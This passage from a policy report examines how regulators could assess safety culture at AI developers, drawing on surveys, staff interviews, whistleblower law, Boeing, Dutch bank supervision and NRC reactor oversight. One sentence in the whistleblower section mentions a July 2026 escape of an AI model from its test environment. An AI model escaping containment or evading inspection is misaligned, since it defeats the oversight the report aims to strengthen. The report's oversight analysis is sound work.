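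This argument works well for a company that wants to improve, because the company can learn from discussing even a flawed score. It helps a government much less, because a regulator deciding whether a developer is fit to release a model may never see those discussions, while the developer will readily quote the score. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, found that questionnaires and interviews gave different results at Norway's rail administration, and concluded that questionnaires alone are not enough. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board likewise wants assessors to compare what workers say with what the company does.

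A government should usually give a bad survey score more weight than a good one. Staff have more reasons to hide a fear of speaking up than to invent one, although a pay dispute might lead some to invent it. A good score is only weak evidence of safety, and it is weaker still if few staff answered.

### The staff who don't answer

Suppose an assessor surveys the 400 people at Larkfield who train, test and release models. Of these, 240 answer, and 48 say they would be afraid to raise a safety concern. Larkfield reports that 20% of its staff are afraid.

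Of the 400 staff, 240 responded, and 48 of those (20%) are afraid. If none of the 160 who didn't respond are afraid, the true figure for all staff is 12% (48 of 400). If all of them are, it is 52% (208 of 400), and the survey alone can't narrow that range.

If 60% of staff respond to the survey and 20% of them are afraid, the share of all staff who are afraid depends on the non-respondents. It is 20% if non-respondents are as likely to be afraid as respondents, and 28% if they are twice as likely (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40%).

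The 240 respondents chose whether to answer, so they aren't a random sample of the 400. A consultant might still report the result as "20%, plus or minus 3 points", but that margin assumes random sampling. The gap between the lowest and highest possible figures for the whole staff always equals the share who didn't answer, which was 28% at BP's refineries and almost 55% for NASA's own employees.

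The extremes are unlikely. Many of the 160 were probably busy, on vacation or tired of surveys, and fear is also a plausible reason for not answering a question about fear. The assessor should therefore try to find out how many of them are afraid. The assessor could pick 40 of the 160 at random and make a serious effort to reach them, perhaps with a short phone call from someone outside the company. If all 40 answer and 14 of them are afraid, the estimate for all staff is 26%, give or take about five points. Some will refuse again, so some uncertainty will remain, though less than before.

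The assessor has to know who didn't answer in order to call them, so the survey can't be completely anonymous. An outside firm can keep the list of respondents separate from their answers and give Larkfield neither the list nor the individual responses. The firm should explain this arrangement honestly, because staff at an AI company will know how easily somebody could match the list to the answers.

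### Surveys at an AI developer

No frontier developer appears to have published a safety climate survey of its own staff, so there is no baseline for judging a first result. A company that offers its own survey as evidence under the EU code should have to show the questions, the response rate and the results for the teams closest to a launch.

Small teams make anonymity hard. A team of six may do important safety work, but the Baker panel's minimum of 15 would rule out separate results for it. Background questions also make people easier to identify. If Larkfield asks its 400 staff which of ten teams they work in, which of three ranks they hold and which of four periods they joined in, the 120 possible combinations will average about three people each. Results for two larger groups can also expose a small one. Anyone who sees the results for a department of 20 and for the 16 engineers in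 it can work out the results for the other four people.

Written comments are riskier still, because a language model could compare their style with years of chat messages and suggest who wrote them. Few employers are better equipped to do this than an AI developer. The assessor should keep the original comments and give the company only paraphrases. For a team as small as six, interviews are probably better than a survey.

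Many staff also own shares that could be worth more than they would otherwise earn in decades. If poor survey results might leak before a share sale, they have a financial reason to answer favorably, even when nobody can trace their answers. The agency would reduce this incentive by promising not to publish scores by company, but the public would then have less information.

Belief in the mission can distort answers in either direction. Someone who joined Larkfield to make AI safe may find it painful to admit that Larkfield is careless. NASA's staff also had a strong sense of mission, and NASA came first in a federal survey of the best places to work in government in 2003, the year it lost the space shuttle Columbia. But a company that hires people who worry about catastrophe may get lower scores than a more reckless competitor whose staff don't take the risk seriously. Governments therefore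 shouldn't rank developers by their climate scores.

Turnover can improve a survey score when nothing else has improved. Suppose 80 of the 400 staff are afraid to speak up, and half of those 80 leave within a year. If four of their 40 replacements are afraid, the share of staff who are afraid falls from 20% to 11%. At NASA, people with less than five years' service tended to give higher scores than most of their longer-serving colleagues, and at a fast-growing AI developer such newcomers may be most of the staff. The assessor should therefore report newcomers' answers separately and send the same questions to people who left in the past year.

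Larkfield surveyed its own staff in a month with no launch, and the results were reassuring. An assessor could send five of the same questions to the launch team in the week after a release, while its members still remember how the last person who objected was treated.

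## Interviewing staff and hearing their concerns

A survey might show that a fifth of a developer's staff are afraid to raise a concern, but to learn what a manager said to a tester in a particular conversation, an assessor has to talk to both of them. The tester will probably say little if the developer chose the interviewees or if a company lawyer is in the room.

### Choosing the interviewees

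An assessor should choose interviewees from the full staff list without the company's help. Suppose the file on Thursday's release lists 14 people who handled the Portuguese failure or sat on the release committee. The assessor should interview all 14, plus another 30 chosen at random from the 400 staff who train, test and release models, with some from every team and rank. The random group helps show whether that release was typical.

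FRC's *Leeds Building Society*, from Britain's corporate governance regulator, describes how the mortgage lender's internal auditors interviewed about 200 colleagues, or 15% of the staff, across all grades, departments and locations. Those staff had to trust colleagues with their answers. Government interviewers are strangers, but they can more credibly promise not to share answers with management.

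The assessor should also interview contractors and people who left in the past year. Former staff no longer risk their jobs by speaking openly, though they may still hold shares in the company or need a reference from it. Choosing them at random from a list of everyone who left is better than relying on volunteers, who are more likely to be angry.

If the assessor reads the log and then calls only the tester, the manager will know who talked. The assessor can prevent this by interviewing everyone on the launch team, including people who have nothing to say, away from the office and for the same length of time.

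A company lawyer's duty is to the company, so staff may speak less freely with one in the room. The assessor may not always be able to exclude the lawyer. Under US law, anyone an agency compels to appear may bring a lawyer, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that allowed it to exclude lawyers who represented both the witness and the company. The commission can now exclude a lawyer only if it has concrete evidence that the lawyer would obstruct the investigation. Legal ethics rules may also require a government lawyer to get the company's consent before questioning its managers. An agency can avoid both problems by having the company agree in advance that staff may speak alone or with their own lawyer.

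### Asking about one decision

As in a survey, questions about past events work better than questions about values. The interviewer should ask people to describe a particular decision, as the investigators did in their 66 Starliner interviews. An assessor might ask the tester:

- When did you first see the failure in Portuguese, and whom did you tell?
- What did you think would happen if you left the grade at "serious"?
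- Who could have moved the launch date?
- When did one of your findings last delay a release?
- Who else should we ask about this?

The tester should give a full account before seeing any documents, because people tend to adjust their memories to match what they read. The interviewer can then show the tester the log and ask about any differences. The interviewer should also ask the manager the same questions separately. The manager may remember asking a technical question while the tester remembers being given an instruction, and both could be honest.

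It helps to have one person ask the questions while another takes notes as close to verbatim as possible. A recording would be more accurate, but it would make some people more guarded, and a court might later order the agency to hand it over.

### Coding the answers and knowing when to stop

Forty-four interviews may produce several hundred pages of notes, and an assessor could find a quotation in them to support almost any conclusion. The usual protection is coding, in which readers label each passage with themes from a written list, such as "manager questioned a grade" or "objection changed the plan". Two people should do this separately, without seeing the speakers' names or ranks, and then compare their labels.

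The percentage of passages on which the readers agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some by chance. Suppose they examine 100 passages for pressure to lower a grade. Both apply the label to 15, neither applies it to 75, and each reader alone applies it to another five, so they agree 90% of the time. But each reader uses the label for 20% of the passages, so they would agree on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Many researchers would accept that figure, but the readers should still discuss the ten passages on which they disagree, because a disagreement often means that they understood a theme differently.

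Researchers usually stop interviewing when new interviews stop raising new themes, a point they call saturation. An assessor can measure this by counting the themes in the first six interviews, then the new themes in each further batch of three. If six testers raise 20 themes, the next three add four and the three after that add one, the last batch has added only 5% of the original 20, and the assessor could reasonably stop. The assessor should keep a separate count for each group, since hearing the same thing from 12 testers is weak evidence of what executives would say.

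Interviews can stop turning up anything new before the assessor has found every serious problem. If one tester in ten knows about a problem, 12 randomly chosen interviews will miss it about 28% of the time (0.9^12), even if everyone who knows about it is willing to say so. Interviews can also repeat each other because the company told everyone what to say. An assessor who has stopped hearing anything new should therefore interview a few people who are likely to disagree, such as someone who moved off the launch team.

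The agency's report should describe a pattern only if several people from more than one team mentioned it, and should paraphrase them. This rule would exclude the tester's account, since nobody else heard the manager's question. The assessor can still use the account to decide where to look, and then report that the log shows testers lowering grades in launch weeks without giving reasons. Before each interview, the assessor should explain what they can't keep confidential, such as an immediate danger to life.

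### More than 250 interviews about Boeing

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety management. The review panel, which included specialists from NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. According to FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analyzed seven surveys that the company and two unions had run. Over 11 weeks, it held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, with people ranging from line workers to a member of Boeing's board.

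The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Executives described a "Safety Journey" begun after the crashes, with new committees, training and reporting tools. Many employees didn't know what these efforts were for, and staff in every discipline doubted that they would last. Boeing's written procedures followed international standards, but the panel thought the average employee would not learn what to do from them. The panel asked for data on whether measures to protect certain engineers' judgment were working, and Boeing provided none.

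These engineers work for Boeing but approve designs on the FAA's behalf, so a manager who wants an approval could pressure them. Boeing had moved them under separate supervisors to prevent this. In interviews, some said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Others said their assignments changed after they raised concerns, though they hadn't asked for a change. An assessor who relied on the organization chart would have concluded that Boeing had solved the problem.

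The panel also interviewed FAA employees and heard of cases where FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's own specialists without consulting them. A government assessing an AI developer should likewise interview the officials who deal with that developer.

The panel's method had several weaknesses. Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some employees said its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. This probably made the company look better, so the critical findings are more believable. But the interview team wrote its criteria for evaluating the answers after the interviews, which could have biased the results in either direction. The panel also rarely reported how many people made a given complaint, so readers can't tell a widespread problem from a few vivid stories.

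Later reviews mostly supported the panel's concerns. After the cover over an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Workers had removed the cover during production without recording it, and investigators never established who had removed it. The board also recommended a new independent review of Boeing's safety culture. In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective.

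The FAA agreed with all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed only to Boeing. The agency said in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it was tracking the completion of each one. That is a promising start, but tracking recommendations doesn't ensure that anyone carries them out.

### Psychologists in the boardroom

After the 2008 financial crisis, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, decided that it had paid too little attention to how the leaders of financial firms behaved. Since 2010, it has sent organizational psychologists into banks, insurers and pension funds. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015) describes how it conducts these examinations.

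The examiners first choose one important decision, such as a merger, and read the minutes and analyses behind it. They meet the management board in person to explain what they are doing. Each director is then asked to fill in a questionnaire about the board and their own behavior, though some have sent a résumé instead. The examiners interview directors and other staff about the decision and compare each person's official role with what they actually did.

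Toward the end, two examiners watch a board meeting. They focus less on the subject than on who speaks, how often, whom the chair calls on, and what happens when somebody disagrees. Each examiner then sorts the evidence alone before the team sorts it together. The team accepts a pattern only if evidence from several methods supports it. Supervisors who took no part in the examination then challenge the conclusions.

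Directors at one institution kept using the word "respect", so the examiners asked each of them what they meant by it. The examiners concluded that the directors were still getting to know one another and that politeness was preventing frank criticism. The examiners would not have learned this from documents, and a survey might have counted the respect as a strength.

People disagree about whether directors behave naturally in front of examiners. The chief executive of Aegon, a Dutch insurer, said an observed meeting felt normal within minutes. In *To catch a frisbee* (Smeehuijzen, Conley and colleagues, 2018), others said that directors behaved unnaturally and that boards kept controversial subjects off the agenda when the Dutch central bank (DNB) was watching.

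An observer at Larkfield's release committee on Wednesday would have seen five people courteously approve a model with no "serious" findings, but would have missed the important argument, which took place the evening before. Observers should therefore read the log before they attend, watch more than one meeting, choose at least one at short notice, and ask members afterward what they had settled in advance.

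It is hard to say how well the Dutch method works. By 2015 DNB had conducted 52 examinations and found serious problems in the culture of more than half the boards it assessed. A consultancy that evaluated the program reported mostly positive reactions, and DNB says some examinations led to the dismissal of directors. Smeehuijzen and colleagues interviewed 25 people in 2016, including ten from supervised institutions. Most of those ten saw little or no effect in their own organizations. DNB had not measured the starting point, so the researchers could not determine whether anything had improved. They admired the method's psychology but doubted that better board meetings would change the culture of a company with tens of thousands of employees, especially since DNB had only about ten people doing this work.

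The bankers mostly wanted the Dutch central bank (DNB) to do more of this work, for example by following up and looking further down the organization. But some feared that what they said in a conversation meant to be based on trust would reach the officials who can bar people from senior jobs. DNB said this rarely or never happened. An agency overseeing AI developers would face the same suspicion if its interviewers worked closely with its enforcement staff.

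DNB's later *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) reviewed its examinations of 19 banks. It found that most had tried to improve how they made decisions, but that leaders at half of them still chose quick fixes without looking for causes. About half the banks were optimistic about their own risk culture, and these allowed even less critical discussion than the others. At one bank that officially gave risk management a high priority, executives paid close attention only to commercial successes. Nobody at the top acknowledged the deals that staff had turned down as too risky, and employees concluded that commercial success mattered more. To check for the same problem at Larkfield, an assessor could ask whom its leaders last thanked for delaying a launch.

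The improvements are weak evidence for the method because most of these banks had already worried DNB, and DNB was judging the effects of its own work. Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019) also suggest in *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* that the method's fairly warm reception may depend on Dutch business culture. American AI executives with ready access to lawyers might be less willing to discuss their group dynamics with a civil servant.

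### Grievance, coaching, loyalty and hindsight

An assessor should not discount an employee's account only because the employee has a grievance, such as being passed over for promotion. Such an employee may exaggerate the developer's faults, but people who raise safety problems often end up with grievances. The assessor should ask for dates, names and documents, and check the parts of the account that can be verified.

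Assessors can detect coaching more easily than they can undo it. If six people use the same unusual phrase, they may have heard it at the same briefing. Assessors should ask what the company told staff before the interviews and request any slides. A briefing can be harmless, since nervous staff may want someone to explain their rights. Even coached staff will struggle to give rehearsed answers about what happened at a particular time on a particular day.

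Loyal staff are often harder to interview than angry ones. They may believe that criticism would help a less careful competitor, or that an outsider would misunderstand an ordinary disagreement at work. They might speak more freely if asked what they would fix with another month before each launch, because answering doesn't require them to accuse anyone.

Memory is the hardest problem, because people who know the outcome can honestly misremember what they thought beforehand, as some Starliner interviewees may have done. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students were later asked to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they thought had happened.

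Messages from the time are the best check on what staff remember about a launch that went badly. An assessor with continuing access could also ask staff before a launch to write down what worries them most and how likely it is, then seal the answers. Interviewing people about launches that went well would help too, since the same rushed habits may have preceded both kinds of launch.

### Testing the channel for concerns

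Larkfield should have a way for staff to report a safety concern without going through their manager, and the assessor should examine how the company handles actual reports. Suppose Larkfield received 12 reports last year and closed seven of them in an average of 21 days. The other five, four of which concern launches, have been open for more than 150 days. An average that covers only closed cases leaves out the hard ones, so the assessor should also ask for the age of every open case.

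The share of concerns that investigators uphold is hard to interpret. A low share may mean that they dismiss concerns too readily, or that staff report small doubts early, which is healthy. If nearly every concern is upheld, staff may be reporting only what they can prove. The assessor should compare the share upheld across different subjects and read some of the dismissed cases. If a company upholds most complaints about expenses but none about release decisions, the assessor should ask it to explain the difference.

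Who investigates a concern also matters. At Boeing, managers who set pay and promotions could end up investigating reports from their own part of the company. Employees doubted that the reporting portal, Speak Up, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers. The FAA panel could not verify that concerns raised this way were systematically recorded and resolved, and people who did file reports often never learned the outcome.

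An assessor can test whether an AI developer records the concerns its staff raise by asking each interviewee about the last concern they raised and looking for it in the company's records. If staff describe 20 concerns and only six appear in any log, the official count is a poor measure of how often people speak up. With the board's permission, the assessor could also submit a harmless test report, time the response, and check whether the sender can be identified from system logs.

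The assessor should then find out what happened to the people who spoke up, comparing their pay, assignments and departures over the two years after they spoke up with those of similar colleagues. Retaliation can be as subtle as a duller project, so the assessor should also ask these people directly whether they experienced any. If reports were anonymous, the assessor may have to use the reporting channel to invite the people who made them to come forward.

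Zero reports is a bad sign in a large group doing risky work. If one person in 100 raised a concern each year, a group of 400 would produce four reports on average, and a year with none would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Three months with none would happen about 37% of the time, so that is not suspicious. In a 2020 study, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that US companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. More reporting may not have caused this, but a government shouldn't treat a rise in reports as a failure.

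### What staff may legally tell an outsider

Staff have sometimes had good reason to fear talking to outsiders. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It then released most former employees from such promises, dropped the terms from its standard exit paperwork, and later published its policy on raising concerns. An assessor should still read what the last ten people to leave any developer signed, including the terms for selling their shares.

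A more recent dispute shows how hard retaliation is to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an assessor with internal access could check when the complaint against her arrived, who investigated it, and how the company had handled similar complaints.

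US law protects AI staff unevenly. Many states protect people who report violations of the law, but a dangerous model may not violate any. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act can protect employees of publicly traded companies whose disclosures involve securities fraud or a breach of securities rules. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee if they had foreseen the July 2026 escape from the test environment and warned the government.

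California's Senate Bill 53 covers some dangers that are not illegal, but only catastrophic ones, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to National Law Review, it protects employees who work on risk assessment, safety management or incident response. A state task force had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, but San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that qualifying became much harder after late bargaining with industry. Larkfield's tester would probably qualify, but a product engineer who noticed the same failure might not.

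The California law also requires large developers to give these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. As Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains, the developer must send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. An assessor can check this easily, because each case should have a dated series of updates.

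Congress may go further. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would provide nearly identical protections and extend them to contractors. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still fighting over other parts of that bill in mid-November. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they protect contractors and former staff as well as employees.

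An agency can write some protection for interviewees into its access agreement with the developer without waiting for Congress to legislate. The developer would release current staff, former staff and contractors from any confidentiality terms that would stop them from talking to the assessor, and would promise not to punish those who talk or try to identify them. The assessor should give every interviewee a copy of the agreement, because they can't rely on a promise that only the developer's lawyers have read.

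## Inspecting over months and years

An assessor who spent a week at Larkfield in March would have met careful people with time to talk. But in launch week, one of those people lowered a grade without giving a reason. If Larkfield has five launch weeks a year, a visit in one random week has about a 90% chance of missing them all, and visits in four random weeks still have about a two-thirds chance. The company usually knows when visitors are coming, so it can also tidy up beforehand. A single visit also can't show a trend, such as whether forty unrepaired faults are a growing backlog or the remainder of a much larger one.

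Nuclear regulators deal with this by keeping inspectors at the plant.

### How the NRC watches a reactor

The NRC has used its Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. It replaced a rating system with a reputation for being inconsistent, subjective and opaque, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). The agency rated each reactor about once every two years under the old system and now does so every three months (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Reactor Oversight Process*).

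At least two resident inspectors work at each site. They walk through the plant, watch the control room and respond when something breaks. They also screen every entry in the company's corrective action record, a duty the NRC added after a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Specialists from regional offices inspect areas such as fire protection, engineering and emergency drills. Until recently, all this routine inspection took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical site, and every plant got it, however good its record.

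The plants also report nearly two dozen performance indicators each quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and the NRC checks the figures.

Inspectors grade each finding by how much it added to the risk of an accident. For most reactor equipment, a finding is Green if it raised the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core by less than one in a million. It is White up to one in 100,000, Yellow up to one in 10,000, and Red above that. The grades and indicators place each reactor in one of five columns. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) describes how scrutiny increases across the columns. A plant in Column 1 gets only routine inspection. The regional office adds more in Columns 2 and 3, and headquarters gets involved in Columns 4 and 5.

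About 99% of the grades are Green, so the colors alone give little warning. Inspectors therefore also tag a finding with its main cultural cause, if it has one. The tags cover how people do their work, how the plant finds and fixes problems, and whether staff feel free to raise concerns.

### What the cultural tags predicted

*Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) reports NRC staff's findings from 15 years of these tags. Among Column 1 plants, 42% of those that received 14 or more tags in one year for how people did their work moved to closer scrutiny the next year, compared with 18% of those with fewer. The results were almost the same for tags given for failing to find and fix problems.

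The tags were therefore a useful reason to look harder at a plant, but most of the heavily tagged plants did not get worse the next year. Part of the connection between tags and later decline may come from the inspectors, since those who already worry about a plant probably look harder and find more. The tags also almost never picked up fear of speaking up, as inspectors used the tag for a poor environment for raising concerns only three times in 15 years.

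The NRC was much worse at acting on the tags than at collecting them. Before 2015, it could open a formal "cross-cutting issue" after four findings with the same tag in a year. Reviewers thought this gave companies too little time to respond, so the agency raised the threshold to six findings in each of three consecutive review periods, or a larger total across a whole area. No plant has met the new threshold for either of the two main areas. But the number of Green findings also fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, largely because the NRC changed how it screened them. A government that sets a threshold for AI developers should recalculate it whenever inspectors change how they decide which findings to record.

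Two plants show the risk of accepting a company's own explanation of its problems. Both had cultural warnings in 2008 and entered Column 3. Inspectors read the companies' analyses of what had gone wrong, judged that the analyses had identified the right cultural causes, and decided against an independent check. Both plants were back in Column 3 in 2010 and under the NRC's most intensive oversight by 2011.

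### Inspection Procedure 95003

When a plant reaches Column 4, the NRC inspects it under procedure 95003, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4* (2022). The NRC first decides whether the plant can keep running in the meantime.

The company then commissions outsiders to assess its safety culture. The NRC expects a new assessment if the latest one is more than 12 months old. NRC specialists check whether the assessors covered every important group, including contractors and senior executives at headquarters, and whether enough people took part. They also read samples of the raw interview notes to see whether the notes support the conclusions.

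How much the NRC does next depends on how good that assessment was. If it was sound, the specialists concentrate on how the company responded. If they have little confidence in it, they can redo the whole assessment. In that case, at least two people must examine each cultural trait independently, using at least two methods. The NRC picks focus group members at random and conducts no surveys of its own.

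Under guidance the NRC issued in April 2025, assessors might count how often managers mention deadlines and how often they mention safety, or check whether performance reviews cover safety decisions. They also read budget minutes and the rules for managers' bonuses. Low morale doesn't count against a plant unless it contributes significantly to a cultural weakness. The same rule would be sensible at an AI developer where staff are angry about pay.

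Most of the team must come from other regions or headquarters, because the local inspectors may have missed the decline. The team also has to judge whether the NRC responded properly as the plant got worse, though its report on that question is not public. The NRC budgets 3,000 hours for one of these inspections, about as much as 18 months of the old routine program.

Only five plants went through this process between 2006 and the 2023 review. McKenna calls it highly effective because none of them returned to Column 3 or 4. That is encouraging, but two of the five, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, closed permanently in 2016 and 2019, and plants inspected at their worst would tend to improve anyway. In every case the reviewers studied, the NRC's failure to prompt earlier action contributed to the decline.

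### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and over several years the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold pressure, was keeping the water in.

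The plant's ratings were good. Its performance indicators were Green, and the leak was too small to breach the limit on lost coolant. But there were plenty of other signs of trouble. Filters on the radiation monitors had been clogging with rust since 1999, and by late 2001 workers were changing them about every other day. During a shutdown in 2000, staff photographed rust-red acid deposits running down from the lid. An NRC inspector received a report with that photograph, but nobody at the agency followed it up. The company had also spent a decade postponing a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean.

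Then the NRC deferred the inspection that would have found the hole. In August 2001, after another plant discovered dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the agency asked the most vulnerable plants to check theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a shutdown planned for the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but settled for a compromise date of February 16. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost, and that it had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting.

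Congress's auditors concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have prevented the corrosion. Inspectors had asked fewer questions because they considered Davis-Besse a good performer. They had also been given false information. FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and juries later convicted two former employees. A regulator that relies on a company's account of its own checks can still be misled, however many hours it spends on inspections.

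The plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy investigated and blamed managers for putting production first and doing only the minimum the rules required. Outside consultants assessed the culture in 2003 through interviews, observation and a survey, and found that weaknesses remained a year after the discovery. Late that year, another staff survey showed attitudes getting worse in some departments, and NRC inspectors were not satisfied that the operators were ready to restart the reactor.

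A special NRC panel had drawn up a list of what FirstEnergy must do before restarting the plant. It covered replacing the lid, but also the corrective action program, the quality of engineering and the performance of managers. The NRC allowed the restart in March 2004, but ordered five years of annual outside assessments of the plant's operations, engineering, corrective actions and safety culture. It also ordered a shutdown partway through the next fuel cycle to look for leaks.

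Afterward, NRC staff proposed either regulating safety culture or routinely inspecting it. The commissioners rejected both options and told staff to expand the system of tags instead. They also told staff not to survey plant workers.

### Lighter inspection since 2025

The NRC has cut back much of this system. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and a presidential order of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The commissioners approved the main changes in January and March 2026, as recorded in two memos both titled *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026; Herrera, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), describes them as the most substantial revisions since the process began. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the plants will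 also take over the mock attacks that test their guards.

| Part of the system | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection per site | About 2,000 hours a year | About 1,250 hours a year |
| Engineering inspection | 280 hours a year on average | 175 hours every three years |
| Team inspection of how a plant finds and fixes problems | Every two years | Every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope |
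| Several White findings | Three in one area led to Column 3 | They no longer add up to Column 3 |
| Cultural tags | A specific cause | One of three broad areas |
| Green findings | Could include problems with no effect yet | Only problems with an actual impact |
| Mock attacks | The NRC leads them | The plants lead them by 2028, and the NRC observes |

The best argument for the cuts is that reactors have become safer while inspection barely changed. King reports that events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years, and that yearly emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half what they were in the program's first five years. Inspection hours fell by only 7%. *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* credits some of the improvement to equipment that plants added after the 2011 Fukushima accident. NEI, the industry's lobby group, argues that modernized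 oversight will improve safety by directing effort toward real risks.

Some inspections also seem to have found little. Over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings under the procedure for finding and fixing problems. Twelve were White, and the large team that came every two years found none of them. NRC staff wanted to abolish the team inspection, but the commissioners kept a smaller version.

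But the falling numbers don't show how safe the plants would have been with less inspection, since inspection may have helped to bring the numbers down. In *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) approved most of the cuts but pointed out that engineering inspections look for equipment that is close to failing, so their findings will usually seem minor. Marzano also warned that several changes at once "may turn a proactive process into a reactive one". The NRC staff's own list of drawbacks includes missing hidden faults and discovering declining performance later. The staff also recommended spending less time reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem that nearly destroyed Davis-Besse.

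The longer intervals delay the discovery of faults. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, inspectors who come every T months and never overlook it will find it after T/2 months on average. If each inspection catches it with probability q, the average delay is T(1/q − 1/2). For a fault that an inspection catches half the time, moving from annual to three-yearly visits raises the average delay from 18 months to four and a half years. Resident inspectors may notice some of these faults sooner, but they now have more subjects to cover.

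The NRC's cuts to reporting may do more harm to its knowledge of plant culture than its cuts to inspection hours, though the cuts to hours worry critics more. A plant can now have several White findings without reaching Column 3. Inspectors will also record fewer small problems and tag them less precisely. Companies must still fix these problems, but the agency will be less likely to notice when several share a cause.

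The commissioners ordered a review of the combined effects, with the main assessment currently targeted for December 2028. In September 2026, two senior Democrats on the congressional spending committees sent the NRC a letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, asking which inspections it had deferred or narrowed and what decline in safety would make it restore a rule. The same month, the agency proposed further changes to licensing and oversight (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). It is too early to know whether lighter inspection has made any reactor less safe.

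### An inspector at Larkfield

No AI developer has a resident government inspector, although one bill in Congress would place evaluators inside companies to test models. An inspector judging the organization would need a desk, a badge and read-only access to several systems, because much of an AI developer's work can't be seen by walking around the office.

With that access, the inspector could see the tester lower the grade on Tuesday evening and ask about it on Wednesday morning, before the release committee met. They could sit in on release meetings, track how much computing time safety tests got, and reread 20 dismissed alerts a week to see whether the reviewers had been right to dismiss them. They could also visit the company and its contractors before a run began to check that the test environment was sealed.

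Larkfield could report a few indicators each month, such as the number of serious failures open for more than 30 days, the share of severity grades that staff lowered during launch weeks, and the share of required tests completed before release. The inspector should occasionally recalculate them from the original logs. Good indicators can coexist with serious safety problems, as they did at Davis-Besse.

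Inspectors who stay for years may come to see the company's habits as normal. The NRC limits how long its inspectors can stay at one site. An AI agency should probably rotate its inspectors every year or two, and should have a second team repeat some of their checks.

### When to visit, and when findings expire

Some events should bring in extra inspectors immediately. Nobody has run such a system at an AI developer, so the deadlines below are only a starting point.

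| Event | What to check first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A model that is more capable, or has wider permissions, than any the company has run | Whether the tests covered this version, and who could have stopped it | Before release, or before staff use it for their own work |
| An incident, even a harmless one or one at a contractor | The original logs, and whether the same fault exists elsewhere | Two days |
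| The departure of a safety lead | Their unresolved objections, in a private interview, and who now has their authority | Two weeks |
| A revised safety framework | Which promises changed, and which test results the company had at the time | Before the new version takes effect |

The agency should decide whether an event triggers a visit, because a developer could otherwise avoid one by calling a new model an update. The agency should also make some visits at random. If inspectors came only after reported incidents, a developer that hid its incidents would be inspected less often than one that reported them.

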